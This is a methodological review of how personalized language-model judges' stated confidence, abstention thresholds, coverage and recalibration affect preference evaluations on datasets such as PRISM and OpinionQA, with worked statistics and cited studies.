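GPT-4o's 480 confident cases on OpinionQA could cover nearly all of the roughly 200 respondents on two or three of the 15 questions, or the same 32 or so respondents on every question. In the first scenario, its confidence would depend on the question, perhaps because most people choose the same option. In the second, it would depend on the respondent, as it should if the judge's confidence comes from the profile.

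Pooling the questions can make confidence look informative about people when it isn't. In an invented example with two questions, 80% of respondents choose the popular option on the first and 60% do on the second. The judge always predicts the popular option and is confident much more often on the first question.

| | Confident cases | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 128 of 160 correct (80%) | 32 of 40 correct (80%) |
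| Question 2 | 12 of 20 correct (60%) | 108 of 180 correct (60%) |
| Both questions | 140 of 180 correct (78%) | 140 of 220 correct (64%) |

The confident cases are 14 points more accurate overall, but within either question the judge's confidence doesn't help identify which respondents it predicted correctly. Some or all of GPT-4o's 20-point gap on OpinionQA could have arisen this way. Dong and colleagues don't break their results down by question, so we can't tell how much.

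The test with three facts used the same 15 questions, so the questions alone can't explain why the number of confident cases fell from 480 to 239. This is only a partial answer, because a shorter profile might have lowered GPT-4o's certainty by a similar amount for every respondent. In that case, the cases that stayed above 80 could still come from a few one-sided questions.

The small number of questions also makes the accuracy without a persona imprecise. With no profile, the judge sees essentially the same prompt for all 200 respondents to a question, so the 57.5% accuracy depends on little more than 15 separate verdicts. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average would be 15/√15, or about 4 points. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so it has many prompts but usually only one person's choice for each pair of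 answers, too few to compare different people's preferences on the same pair.

### A warning from tests of web pages

A study of a task with no personas shows how misleading confident agreement can be. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) asked a language model to predict the winners of A/B tests, in which a website shows some visitors its existing page (A) and others a new version (B) to measure which does better. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions and so has a commercial interest in the results, but the company fixed its main test in advance and published an unfavourable outcome.

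The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which saw screenshots of both pages and voted 16 to 20 times on each A/B test. Dooskin measured confidence by how much these votes agreed, not by a number the judge stated. In the main set of 330 tests, keeping only the cases where at least 80% of the votes agreed seemed to help, but Dooskin chose that threshold from four after seeing the results. In the check it had fixed in advance, the company kept only unanimous verdicts. This check used 109 A/B tests from the same collection that had not been used in calibration, although an earlier set-up of the judge had already scored about 103 of them.

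The votes were unanimous in 33 of the 109 tests. These verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests the two had in common, but only 25 of the 33 (75.8%) were right. Always picking the new page would have been right in 31 of the 33 (93.9%).

Dooskin uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the verdicts and outcomes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge chose B 27 times and A six times, while B won 31 times and A twice. So *p*ₑ = (27/33 × 31/33) + (6/33 × 2/33) = 0.780, and κ = (0.758 − 0.780)/(1 − 0.780) = −0.10.

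This is too little data to show that the judge's confidence was worthless. Page A won only two tests, and kappa would have risen to 0.34 if the judge had got both right. The study calls the result inconclusive and estimates that a proper test would need about 140 unanimous verdicts.

The votes do show that a judge can give the same answer every time without being accurate. Dooskin attributes the errors to popular beliefs about which designs work, which the model presumably learned in training. Fifteen people with experience running A/B tests had the same problem on a separate set of 50 tests. They agreed fairly well with one another (κ = 0.53), but their answers matched the actual outcomes no better than chance (κ = −0.03).

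Common beliefs about good answers are probably more useful on PRISM, because its labels are people's preferences and many people share those beliefs. A personalized judge could then be consistent, confident and right for most users without using the profile. An accuracy of 90% on confident cases therefore needs a baseline, like the rule that always picks B, applied to the same cases.

### Controls that would settle the question

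Three further tests could separate confidence about the person from confidence about the answers. The table shows the expected result of each test if the judge's stated confidence reflected only one of the two.

| Test on the confident cases | Confidence comes from the profile | Confidence comes from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same |
| Swap in another person's persona | Verdicts change and accuracy falls | Verdicts and accuracy stay the same |
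| Compare respondents to the same question | Confident predictions are more accurate than the rest | Confident and remaining predictions are equally accurate |

No published study appears to have run any of these tests on the cases where a personalized judge is confident. Several studies have run similar tests on all cases, mostly in related tasks.

To measure how much the persona contributes to accuracy, the researcher should record which cases the judge was confident about with the persona, then rerun the same cases without it. Asking for a new certainty rating would defeat the purpose, because the rating should always be low without a profile. If *b* is the number of cases that only the judge with the persona gets right, *c* the number that only the judge without it gets right, and *n* the number of confident cases, the persona's contribution is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. With *n* = 120, *b* = 14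 and *c* = 2, the contribution is 10 percentage points. If the persona made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time.

A researcher could test this on OpinionQA without running the model again by predicting, for each confident case, the option that most of the other respondents to that question chose. If this rule were also right about 80% of the time, GPT-4o's confidence would add little information about individuals.

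Recent studies suggest that simply predicting a person's answers from how often other people gave each answer can be hard to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, gave 14 decision models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees and had them predict each person's answers to 68 survey items about work. Every model's probabilities predicted a person's answers worse than the frequencies of other respondents' answers did. A regression fitted to the profile fields improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so the profiles were nearly uninformative about the answers.

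A longer profile doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more accurate. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), models that answered as particular people had an accuracy of 0.748 with rich individual data and 0.746 with demographics alone. Random answers scored 0.629. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had GPT-4 and three other models complete a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote a set of Facebook posts. The models' answers were not consistently more accurate with the posts than with no text at all.

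*Aplaud* (2026) found the opposite with models trained on survey data. Removing the profile lowered the accuracy of every method tested. The profiles may have helped because they included not only demographics but also each person's answers to the ten survey questions that best characterized them. A personalized judge with profiles like these might have better reason to be confident than GPT-4o did with nine demographic facts.

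In a persona-swap test, the judge sees the same two answers with someone else's profile, and the researcher still scores the verdict against the original person's choice. On PRISM, *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) had a language model label which reply a user would prefer, using two types of profile. The labels matched for 87.2% of the pairs. This fits the idea that the answers largely determine the verdict on PRISM, although two profiles that suggested similar tastes would also produce many identical labels.

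The effect of replacing a user's history depends heavily on whose history is used instead. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) tested a model that categorizes news articles using six items from a user's history. For users the model had not seen before, their own history gave 7.9 points more accuracy than a random user's. The advantage over a similar user's history was only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a history on the right topics rather than from having that particular person's. Comparing only against a random user's history would have made the model look much more personalized than it was.

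*Less Is Personal* (2026) deals with this by replacing an item in the profile with another user's item that has similar content and is about as relevant to the query. For a demographic persona, a researcher could swap profiles between two people who match on everything except one relevant fact, such as political party. If GPT-4o's confident verdicts changed with the party, that would show they depend on the profile. They could still rest on a stereotype, so the researcher would also have to check that the original profile gave more accurate verdicts than the swapped one.

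To compare people within a question, the researcher calculates the accuracy gap between confident and remaining cases separately for each question, then averages the gaps. This removes any advantage from some questions being easier than others. It requires many questions and many respondents, because a question contributes nothing if the judge is confident about everyone or no one.

A model's predictions can contain some information about how people differ even when they are poor overall. In the Lithuanian survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the decision models ranked respondents about as well as a regression trained on 163 real people's profiles and answers. The models' forecasts were worse than forecasts based on other respondents' answer frequencies, mainly because the models' average predictions were off. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that rich personas improved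 the correlation between models' answers and people's real ones, although the correlation remained modest and accuracy hardly changed. Comparing people within the same question could therefore show that a judge's confidence contains information about the person that overall accuracy hides.

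## How much is lost when the judge abstains, and whose preferences drop out?

GPT-4o's 90% accuracy on PRISM covers only 120 of 991 cases, so a researcher who kept only its confident verdicts would have no result for the other 88%. The dropped cases may differ from the kept ones in which system users prefer and in who the users are. If they don't, dropping them only makes the results less precise.

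### Coverage at a threshold of 80

The table shows the share of predictions each judge kept, calculated from the counts that Dong and colleagues published.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 46% | 69% | 99% | 90% |
| OpinionQA | 16% | 0.1% | 45% | 97% |
| PRISM | 12% | 15% | 76% | 77% |
| Empathetic Conversations | 0.8% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

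At a confidence threshold of 80, Command R+ kept only two of 3,015 OpinionQA cases, so that threshold is useless for that model on that dataset. Llama 3 70B kept far more cases but gained little from abstaining. On PRISM, withholding 24% of its predictions raised its accuracy only from 72% to 75%.

People abstained about as often as GPT-4o when they used the same certainty scale. On the 300 OpinionQA cases that human annotators also judged, the majority guess reached a certainty of 80 in 14% of cases, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. The annotators may have found the profiles just as uninformative, or both may have avoided high numbers because the scale required strong evidence for them.

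### The cost in correct predictions and in data

Most of what GPT-4o's threshold withheld was correct.

| Dataset | Correct predictions withheld | Errors withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | 266 of 494 (54%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| PRISM | 612 of 720 (85%) | 259 of 271 (96%) |
| OpinionQA | 1,526 of 1,911 (80%) | 1,009 of 1,104 (91%) |
| Empathetic Conversations | 295 of 299 (99%) | 207 of 207 (100%) |

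Abstention removes about 1.5 correct predictions for each error on OpinionQA and about 2.4 on PRISM. These counts overstate the loss, because random guesses would be right half the time. Guessing on the 2,535 withheld OpinionQA cases would give about 1,270 correct predictions, about 260 fewer than GPT-4o made.

Abstention also means a study needs more data. To get 500 confident PRISM verdicts from GPT-4o, a researcher would need about 4,100 comparisons (500 × 991/120), or between roughly 3,500 and 4,900 given the uncertainty in the coverage. On OpinionQA, 500 confident verdicts would take about 3,100 comparisons. Running the judge more often is cheap, but each new comparison also needs a user's profile and question, which may be scarce.

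The loss of precision depends on the accuracy of the verdicts as well as their number. The earlier examples calculated system X's share of the verdicts as *p* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), where *a* is the judge's accuracy and *q* is the share of users who prefer X. A researcher who knows *a* can recover *q*:

*q* = (*p* − 1 + *a*)/(2*a* − 1).

Dividing by 2*a* − 1 also magnifies the random error in *p*, so when the two systems are close, *n* verdicts are about as informative as *n*(2*a* − 1)² choices by the users themselves.

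| Judge and dataset | All verdicts | Worth this many user choices | Confident verdicts | Worth this many user choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PRISM | 991 | 203 | 120 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, OpinionQA | 3,015 | 216 | 480 | 175 |
| Llama 3 70B, PRISM | 998 | 196 | 758 | 193 |
| Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | 3,006 | 201 | 1,366 | 231 |

Keeping only GPT-4o's confident verdicts would lose 62% of the information on PRISM but only 19% on OpinionQA. Keeping only Llama 3's would lose almost nothing on PRISM and would gain information on OpinionQA, where its withheld verdicts were right only 57% of the time and mostly added noise. By this measure, Llama 3's confident verdicts are more useful than GPT-4o's because there are many more of them. However, the calculation assumes that users in the confident cases prefer X as often as everyone else does.

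### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the trade-off between coverage and risk at every confidence threshold. The researcher ranks the predictions from most to least confident and keeps a growing share of them. The horizontal axis is coverage, *K*/*N*, and the vertical axis is risk, the error rate among the kept predictions, 1 − *C*/*K*. If confidence is informative, the curve starts low and rises to the judge's overall error rate at 100% coverage; otherwise it is roughly flat.

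The published counts give two points on each of GPT-4o's curves, one at the threshold of 80 and one at full coverage. The table estimates the points between them by adding the withheld cases in random order.

| Coverage | Error rate on PRISM | Error rate on OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 80 (12% on PRISM, 16% on OpinionQA) | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 75% | 27% | 36% |
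| 100% | 27% | 37% |

The true error rates between these two points are probably somewhat lower, because GPT-4o's accuracy also tended to rise with certainty below 80. Still, most of the improvement comes at very low coverage. On this estimate, withholding half the verdicts would lower the error rate by only two or three percentage points.

The curve also allows a fairer comparison between judges, at equal coverage. On OpinionQA, Llama 3 had an error rate of 29% at 45% coverage. GPT-4o's error rate at that coverage was between 29% and 33%, depending on how its certainties below 80 were distributed. The published results therefore give no evidence that GPT-4o would be the better judge for someone who wanted to keep nearly half of the cases.

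Reducing coverage further doesn't always improve accuracy. In Dooskin's web-page tests, requiring more agreement among the judge's votes lowered coverage from 49% to 38% and then to 25%. Kappa, which measures agreement with the real outcomes after correcting for chance, was 0.29, 0.30 and 0.27 at those three levels, with wide margins of error.

Replies without a usable verdict need separate treatment. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that an invalid answer has no defined confidence, and that inventing one could distort the ranking and the curve. GPT-3.5's OpinionQA counts total 2,992, against 3,015 for GPT-4o, perhaps because GPT-3.5 gave no usable reply in the other 23 cases. Counting those cases as abstentions would lower its coverage only from 96.6% to 95.9%, but the drop would be larger for a model that refused more often.

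A more capable judge may be able to keep more verdicts at the same error rate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) measured how many verdicts judges of factual answers could keep under a maximum error rate when they could look up documents. With a 20% limit, the two larger judges kept over 80% of their verdicts on hard questions, while a small one kept under 15%. When the answers came from a stronger model, the best judge kept 53% on one of the hard datasets. At about the same error rate, GPT-4o kept 16% of its verdicts on OpinionQA. A better judge might keep more, but it can't look up a preference that the profile doesn't reveal.

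### A score on the confident cases describes only those cases

Dropping doubtful cases can change which of two systems appears better. Suppose 1,000 users each compare a reply from system X with one from system Y. System X works details from the user's profile into its replies, while system Y follows the wording of the question more closely. The judge is confident in the 120 cases where the profile is relevant, and 65% of those users prefer X. In the other 880 cases, the profile details are a distraction, and 40% of users prefer X. The judge is right 90% of the time when confident and 70% of the time otherwise, as GPT-4o was on PRISM.

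| Cases | Number | Users who prefer X | Verdicts for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 120 | 78 (65%) | 74 (62%) |
| Remaining | 880 | 352 (40%) | 405 (46%) |
| All | 1,000 | 430 (43%) | 479 (48%) |

Y is the better system overall, since 57% of users prefer it. But X wins 62% of the confident verdicts, a lead that would be significant on a standard test (*p* ≈ 0.01). Using all 1,000 verdicts would correctly put Y ahead, by 52% to 48%, but a lead that small could easily be due to chance.

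The error in the confident result comes from selection and from the judge's mistakes. Selection raises X's share from 43% overall to 65% among the confident cases, an error of +22 points. The judge's mistakes then lower it to 62%, an error of −3 points. Even a perfect judge would pick the wrong system if it abstained on the same 880 cases.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) measured both kinds of error by having language models infer race from the names of 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable label for only about half of them. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. About 4.4 years of that overstatement came from which voters Haiku left unlabelled.

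When coverage is as low as 12%, the cases where the judge abstains can overturn almost any result. Among 1,000 users, for example, the judge would be confident about only 120. Even if all 120 preferred X, most users overall would still prefer Y if 57% of the other 880 did.

The systems being compared also affect which cases the judge decides, because its confidence depends on the answers as well as the user's profile. If system X sometimes makes an obvious mistake, the judge will probably be confident about those pairs, and they will count for more than they should. If X were compared with a different system, the judge would be confident about a different set of cases, so X's scores in the two comparisons would be based on different users.

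Dong and colleagues recommend that researchers prioritize confident cases, because those verdicts are more likely to be right and some profiles don't support an inference. They add that a confidence threshold could make comparisons between personalization methods more meaningful. This argument is reasonable if the goal is to find out which system works better for users whose profiles reveal their preferences, but weaker if the goal is to find out which system users in general prefer. Dong and colleagues did not compare any personalization systems, so nobody has checked whether their threshold would produce better rankings.

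### Which people are hard to predict?

The PERSONAJUDGE study, by He and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence about whose preferences a judge gets wrong. It collected 4,200 judgments from 32 annotators, half on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom worked on both, and three people judged each conversation. For each annotator, the judge drew its examples from 40 of that person's judgments and predicted another 60.

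The researchers tested 64 set-ups, combining four models, four kinds of example, and four example counts (one, two, four or eight). Adding the annotator's spoken reasons for past choices raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. Adding a record of clicks and scrolling lowered average accuracy. Collecting the reasons took about five minutes per item, compared with about one minute for the judgment.

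To check whether the judge was learning about the individual, He and colleagues compared its predictions using that person's own examples with its predictions using other annotators' examples. The person's own examples gave higher accuracy, at 47.7% versus 45.0% on harmlessness and 51.5% versus 47.1% on helpfulness. This is good evidence that the judge used some personal information, though the effect is small.

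The researchers report that this advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more, but their figures show this only for harmlessness, where the advantage rose from about zero to 4 points. On helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one example. Part of that may come from a special rule that skipped the step for predicting neutral answers for two annotators who rarely gave them. The judge therefore benefited from a fact about these annotators that wasn't in the examples.

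When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which is where personalization matters most, the judge predicted that person's exact answer 36.7% of the time on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. A random choice among the three answers would score 33%, so the judge was barely better than chance. He et al. argue that only information about the individual could produce this accuracy, because a rule that always predicted the majority answer would score zero, but random guessing comes close without that information.

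The judge also disagreed with the majority answer more often when the annotator did, by 12 percentage points on harmlessness and 15 on helpfulness. This could happen without any personal information, because annotators can only dissent on items that divide people, and a judge is more likely to miss the majority answer on those items whoever it is simulating. A better test would compare the judge's predictions for the dissenter with those for the other two annotators on the same item.

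Averaged over all set-ups, the judge was 1.9 points less accurate on harmlessness than a rule that always predicts the person's most common answer, and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness. Neither difference was statistically significant. The recommended set-up would beat the rule by about 8 points on harmlessness, but the recommendation is based on its results on the same test items.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) had a similar result with real users of a tool that writes personalized research reports. Four judges predicted whether users liked parts of the tool's output. The judges had six examples and the same context as the users, but did no better than always predicting the more common answer.

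The judge was less accurate for people who often answered "neutral", especially on helpfulness (a correlation of −0.89, versus −0.27 on harmlessness). It was also less accurate for people who often disagreed with the other annotators (−0.68 on helpfulness and −0.46 on harmlessness).

The problem with neutral answers is probably that the models rarely predict them. Without personal examples, the models predicted "neutral" for at most 4% of items, whereas the annotators chose it for 44% of the harmlessness items and 31% of the helpfulness items. With examples, the models' share rose to only 10–20%.

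Examples made a large difference for some people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched one harmlessness annotator 18% of the time without examples and 63% of the time on average with them, presumably because that person usually answered "neutral". Among the ten people who did both tasks, how often a person answered "neutral" was fairly stable from one task to the other (a correlation of 0.73), but the judge's accuracy for that person was not (0.18). Someone who is hard to predict on one task may therefore be easy to predict on another.

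He and colleagues did not measure confidence, so these results don't show that a judge would abstain more often on such people. If the judge stated low confidence for them, their preferences would drop out of the confident subset, but if it misjudged them confidently, they would stay in with the wrong preferences. Some may drop out even earlier. The forced-choice PRISM test excluded near-ties, so a participant who often liked both replies equally would contribute fewer cases.

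### Coverage by group and by person

No known study reports a personalized judge's coverage by demographic group or individual. Dong and colleagues give only totals for each dataset. In related tasks, the differences can be large.

In the study of voters' names, Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, along with 68% of White, 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. Its labels therefore put the Black share of the sample at under 10%, when the true share was 25%. This undercount doesn't show up in Haiku's accuracy, which was 89% on the voters it did label.

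Pipal and colleagues also found that telling Haiku a voter's county reduced its coverage, even though the county makes race easier to infer. They suggest that requests draw more refusals when they seem to concern an identifiable person. If personalized judges behave similarly, a more detailed profile could increase abstention for reasons unrelated to persona sparsity.

Refusals can also depend on the persona. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had language models answer a survey about abortion stigma as different personas. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once in three attempts for 60% of personas aged 15 to 18, but for only 7% of those aged 19 to 24. It refused for 43% of very religious personas and 8% of somewhat religious ones. No other model in the study refused. Llama's refusals came from safety training, so they are weak evidence about stated confidence, but they show that refusals can remove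 some groups from the results much more often than others.

Even if a judge abstained equally often for every group, its accuracy could still differ between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that withholding uncertain predictions can widen accuracy gaps between groups even while average accuracy improves. Abstention could still work well for models that are equally accurate for every group before they abstain. Personalized judges may not meet that condition, given how much their accuracy varied between annotators in the PERSONAJUDGE study.

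People with little recorded history may also be more likely to drop out. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, trained a model that scores replies for individual users and estimates how uncertain it is about each user's tastes. It combines the uncertainty *σ*ᵢ from each past choice into an uncertainty *σ* for the user:

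*σ*² = 1/Σ(1/*σ*ᵢ²).

If all choices are equally informative, the uncertainty for a user with three choices is about 2.5 times that for a user with 19. Lee and colleagues also describe a PRISM user whose varied tastes led to high uncertainty. That pattern is less certain to hold in general, because the formula doesn't measure how much a user's choices conflict. Lee and colleagues did not test abstention, but a judge that abstained above a set level of uncertainty would tend to exclude new users first.

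Many people would drop out of PRISM even if coverage were the same for everyone. Participants have 5.7 conversations on average. With one comparison per conversation and a 12% chance of keeping each, the probability that a typical participant has no confident verdict is 0.879^5.7, or about 48%.

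## How should the threshold be set, and what should be done with the withheld cases?

Dong and colleagues chose their threshold of 80 by hand and used it for every model and dataset, but a certainty of 80 doesn't correspond to a fixed accuracy. The table, based on readings from the paper's plots, shows the lowest certainty at which each judge was right about 75% of the time or more.

| Judge | PRISM | OpinionQA |
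|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 (77% right) | 80 (79% right) |
| Command R+ | 70 (84% right) | 70 (75% right) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 (75% right) | 90 (95% right) |

A researcher who wanted only verdicts at least 75% likely to be right would need three different thresholds for these six combinations. A threshold of 80 discards the verdicts Command R+ gave with a stated confidence of 70, which were accurate enough on both datasets. It also keeps the OpinionQA verdicts Llama 3 gave with a stated confidence of 80, which were right only 68% of the time.

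### The cost rule

The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. Suppose an error costs 1, an abstention costs *c*, and a correct prediction costs nothing. If a prediction has probability *p* of being right, making it costs 1 − *p* on average, while withholding it costs *c*. The judge should therefore predict when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

Statisticians call this Chow's rule. If asking the user directly is a quarter as bad as acting on a wrong verdict, then *c* = 0.25 and the judge should predict only when it has at least a 75% chance of being right. With two possible answers, even a guess is right half the time, so a judge should never abstain if *c* is above 0.5.

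The table applies *c* = 0.25 to the published counts. For GPT-4o on PRISM, for example, the threshold of 80 leaves 12 errors and 871 abstentions, so the total penalty is 12 + 871 × 0.25 ≈ 230.

| Judge and dataset | Keep every verdict | Threshold of 80 | Withhold every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PRISM | 271 | 230 | 248 |
| GPT-4o, OpinionQA | 1,104 | 729 | 754 |
| GPT-4o, Personal Reddit | 29 | 85 | 131 |
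| Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | 1,114 | 812 | 752 |

At this penalty, the threshold helps GPT-4o on PRISM and OpinionQA, though it is only slightly better than not using the judge. On Personal Reddit, it nearly triples the total penalty because it withholds hundreds of verdicts that were almost all correct. Even Llama 3's confident verdicts on OpinionQA were right only 71% of the time, so withholding all its verdicts there would result in a lower total penalty than using the threshold.

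Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, and a judge's stated confidence may be far from it. In the earlier example, Judge P's stated confidence was 85% for predictions that were right half the time. Applying the rule to its stated confidence would keep those predictions at an average penalty of 0.5 each, twice the penalty for abstaining. The numbers in Dong and colleagues' prompt are not probabilities. GPT-4o's PRISM verdicts at a certainty of 70 were right 77% of the time, but they would fail a 75% cutoff if we read 70 as a percentage.

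Another approach is to tell the model how its responses will be scored and let it decide when to abstain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with factual questions. In its main prompt, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 point, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so to maximize its expected score, the model should answer only when 2*p* − 1 ≥ 0.4, or *p* ≥ 0.7. The prompt also asked for a confidence rating and included general principles about honesty.

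GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under this payoff prompt, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. If it had answered only when it had at least a 70% chance of being right, no more than about 30% would have been wrong. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same share gave a slightly lower error rate, 32.3%. The payoff prompt did better than this ranking for the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. Nobody appears to have tried the payoff prompt with personas. As with any abstention option built into the prompt, changing the payoffs means running every case again.

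### Recalibrating the numbers

Recalibration converts a judge's stated confidence into an estimate of how often it is right. It requires a set of cases with first-person labels that is kept out of the final evaluation. If the labels were other annotators' guesses, the corrected confidence would estimate agreement with those annotators rather than with the user. Each person's cases should all go in either the recalibration set or the evaluation set, because dividing them between the two could make the correction look better than it would for new users.

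The simplest method replaces each stated number with the accuracy observed at that number. With few labels, it is safer to fit a smooth curve. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, describes two common choices. Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

logit(corrected *p*) = *a* × logit(stated *p*) + *b*, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

For judge P, *a* = 1.82 and *b* = −3.15 would turn a stated confidence of 95% into 90% and one of 85% into 50%, matching its actual accuracy. Beta calibration fits three numbers and can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. Li also allows the correction to depend on features of the case, such as its topic. For a personalized judge, those features could include profile length or the user's demographic group.

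As long as the fitted curve always rises, recalibration keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the risk–coverage curve. It does show which point on the curve meets a given target. For GPT-4o on PRISM, recalibration would show that verdicts at a certainty of 70 meet the 75% cutoff. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 would raise coverage from 12% to between 20% and 58% and lower selective accuracy from 90% to between 79% and 85%. The coverage range is wide because the published percentages only loosely determine how many verdicts were at 70. Each dataset needs its own correction. On OpinionQA, GPT-4o's verdicts at 70 were right only 66% of the time, so the threshold there should stay at 80.

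Li's experiments are a poor guide to how much improvement to expect. They combined the votes of many judges, without personas, on benchmarks with known answers. On JudgeBench, a panel of 38 judges was right 74% of the time before recalibration. Beta calibration then cut the average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer) from 1.2 to 0.016. Each verdict on the wrong side of 50% has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so with an average of 0.016, at most 2.3% of verdicts can be wrong. Rescaling one number per case should not raise accuracy from 74% to almost 98%. Possibly, nearly all the correct answers had the same label, which the recalibration could learn without using the judges' votes.

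Li found that beta calibration started to work well with about 30 labels, but that figure is doubtful for the same reason. A simple calculation suggests more would be needed. If verdicts at one certainty level are right 77% of the time, 100 labels at that level would estimate their accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points. However, wrongly keeping or withholding a verdict near the cutoff adds little to the expected loss. With *c* = 0.25, withholding a verdict that has a 77% chance of being right adds only 0.02.

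### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that reached 80% accuracy on past cases may have done so partly by luck. Jung and colleagues choose the threshold in a way that limits this risk:

1. Set the highest acceptable error rate among kept verdicts, *α*, and the acceptable chance of wrongly approving a threshold, *δ*. These might be 20% and 5%.
2. Collect a calibration set of cases with human labels, and run the judge on all of them.
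3. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the kept verdicts, *n*, and the errors among them, *k*.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, *R*⁺, which is the largest *R* for which P(Bin(*n*, *R*) ≤ *k*) ≥ *δ*.
5. If *R*⁺ is at most *α*, approve the threshold and test the next strictest. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Here Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of errors in *n* independent cases that each have probability *R* of being wrong. With *δ* = 5%, the bound is the highest true error rate that gives at least a 5% chance of no more errors than were observed.

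The fixed order matters because a researcher who tests many thresholds and picks the best may pick one that did well by luck. In a fixed order, the procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it first approves the strictest bad one, and each test has at most a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold.

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy doesn't always rise with confidence. The argument above still holds if the researcher fixes the list of thresholds in advance. The main drawback of an irregular pattern is lower coverage, because the procedure may stop at one bad threshold even though a looser one would have passed. For the same reason, the list should not begin with a threshold that keeps almost no verdicts. Even with no errors, approving a threshold at *α* = 20% and *δ* = 5% requires at least 14 kept verdicts.

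The table applies the bound to verdicts with a certainty of at least 80. The last column is 1 − *R*⁺, the highest accuracy that the data support with 95% confidence.

| Judge and dataset | Errors among kept verdicts | Observed accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PRISM | 12 of 120 | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, OpinionQA | 95 of 480 | 80% | 77% |
| Command R+, PRISM | 16 of 149 | 89% | 84% |
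| Llama 3 70B, PRISM | 188 of 758 | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, Empathetic Conversations | 0 of 4 | 100% | 47% |
| Command R+, OpinionQA | 0 of 2 | 100% | 22% |

GPT-4o's observed error rate on OpinionQA was 19.8%, but the upper bound on its true error rate is 23%, so these data aren't enough to certify 80% agreement. Certification would have required at most 81 errors in the 480 confident cases. If the true error rate is 19.8%, certifying 80% agreement would take around 100,000 confident cases, because 19.8% is so close to the 20% limit.

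The bounds also hold only if the cases are independent, but Dong and colleagues used only 15 of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions, one from each topic. With the modest correlation of 0.05 from the earlier calculation, the upper bound would rise to about 25%. The guarantee also holds only if the researcher chose the threshold of 80 without first looking at the same results.

Jung and colleagues compared their procedure with simpler ones on a set of summaries, where the target was 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. They ran the test 1,000 times, each with 500 calibration cases and *δ* = 10%. Using GPT-4's unadjusted confidence with a threshold of 0.9 reached the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set, with no upper bound, reached it in 47.5%. The full procedure reached it in 90.8%, consistent with the minimum of 90% that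 *δ* = 10% guarantees. Adding the bound reduced the share of verdicts kept only slightly, from 58% to 56%.

A guarantee limits the average error, whereas the cost rule limits the error in each case. Suppose a judge makes 100 predictions with a 95% chance of being right and another 100 with a 65% chance. Together they are right 80% of the time, so keeping all 200 meets an 80% target. The cost rule with *c* = 0.25 would withhold the second hundred.

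For the same reason, a guarantee may not hold for particular people. Suppose 80% of the kept verdicts concern native English speakers, for whom the judge is wrong 10% of the time, and 20% concern other users, for whom it is wrong 40% of the time. The overall error rate is 16%, so with a large enough calibration set the procedure would certify that the judge meets a 20% target, even though its error rate for the second group is twice that. A researcher could run the procedure separately for each group if each had enough labels. Guarantees for individuals are usually impractical, since PRISM participants averaged fewer than six conversations.

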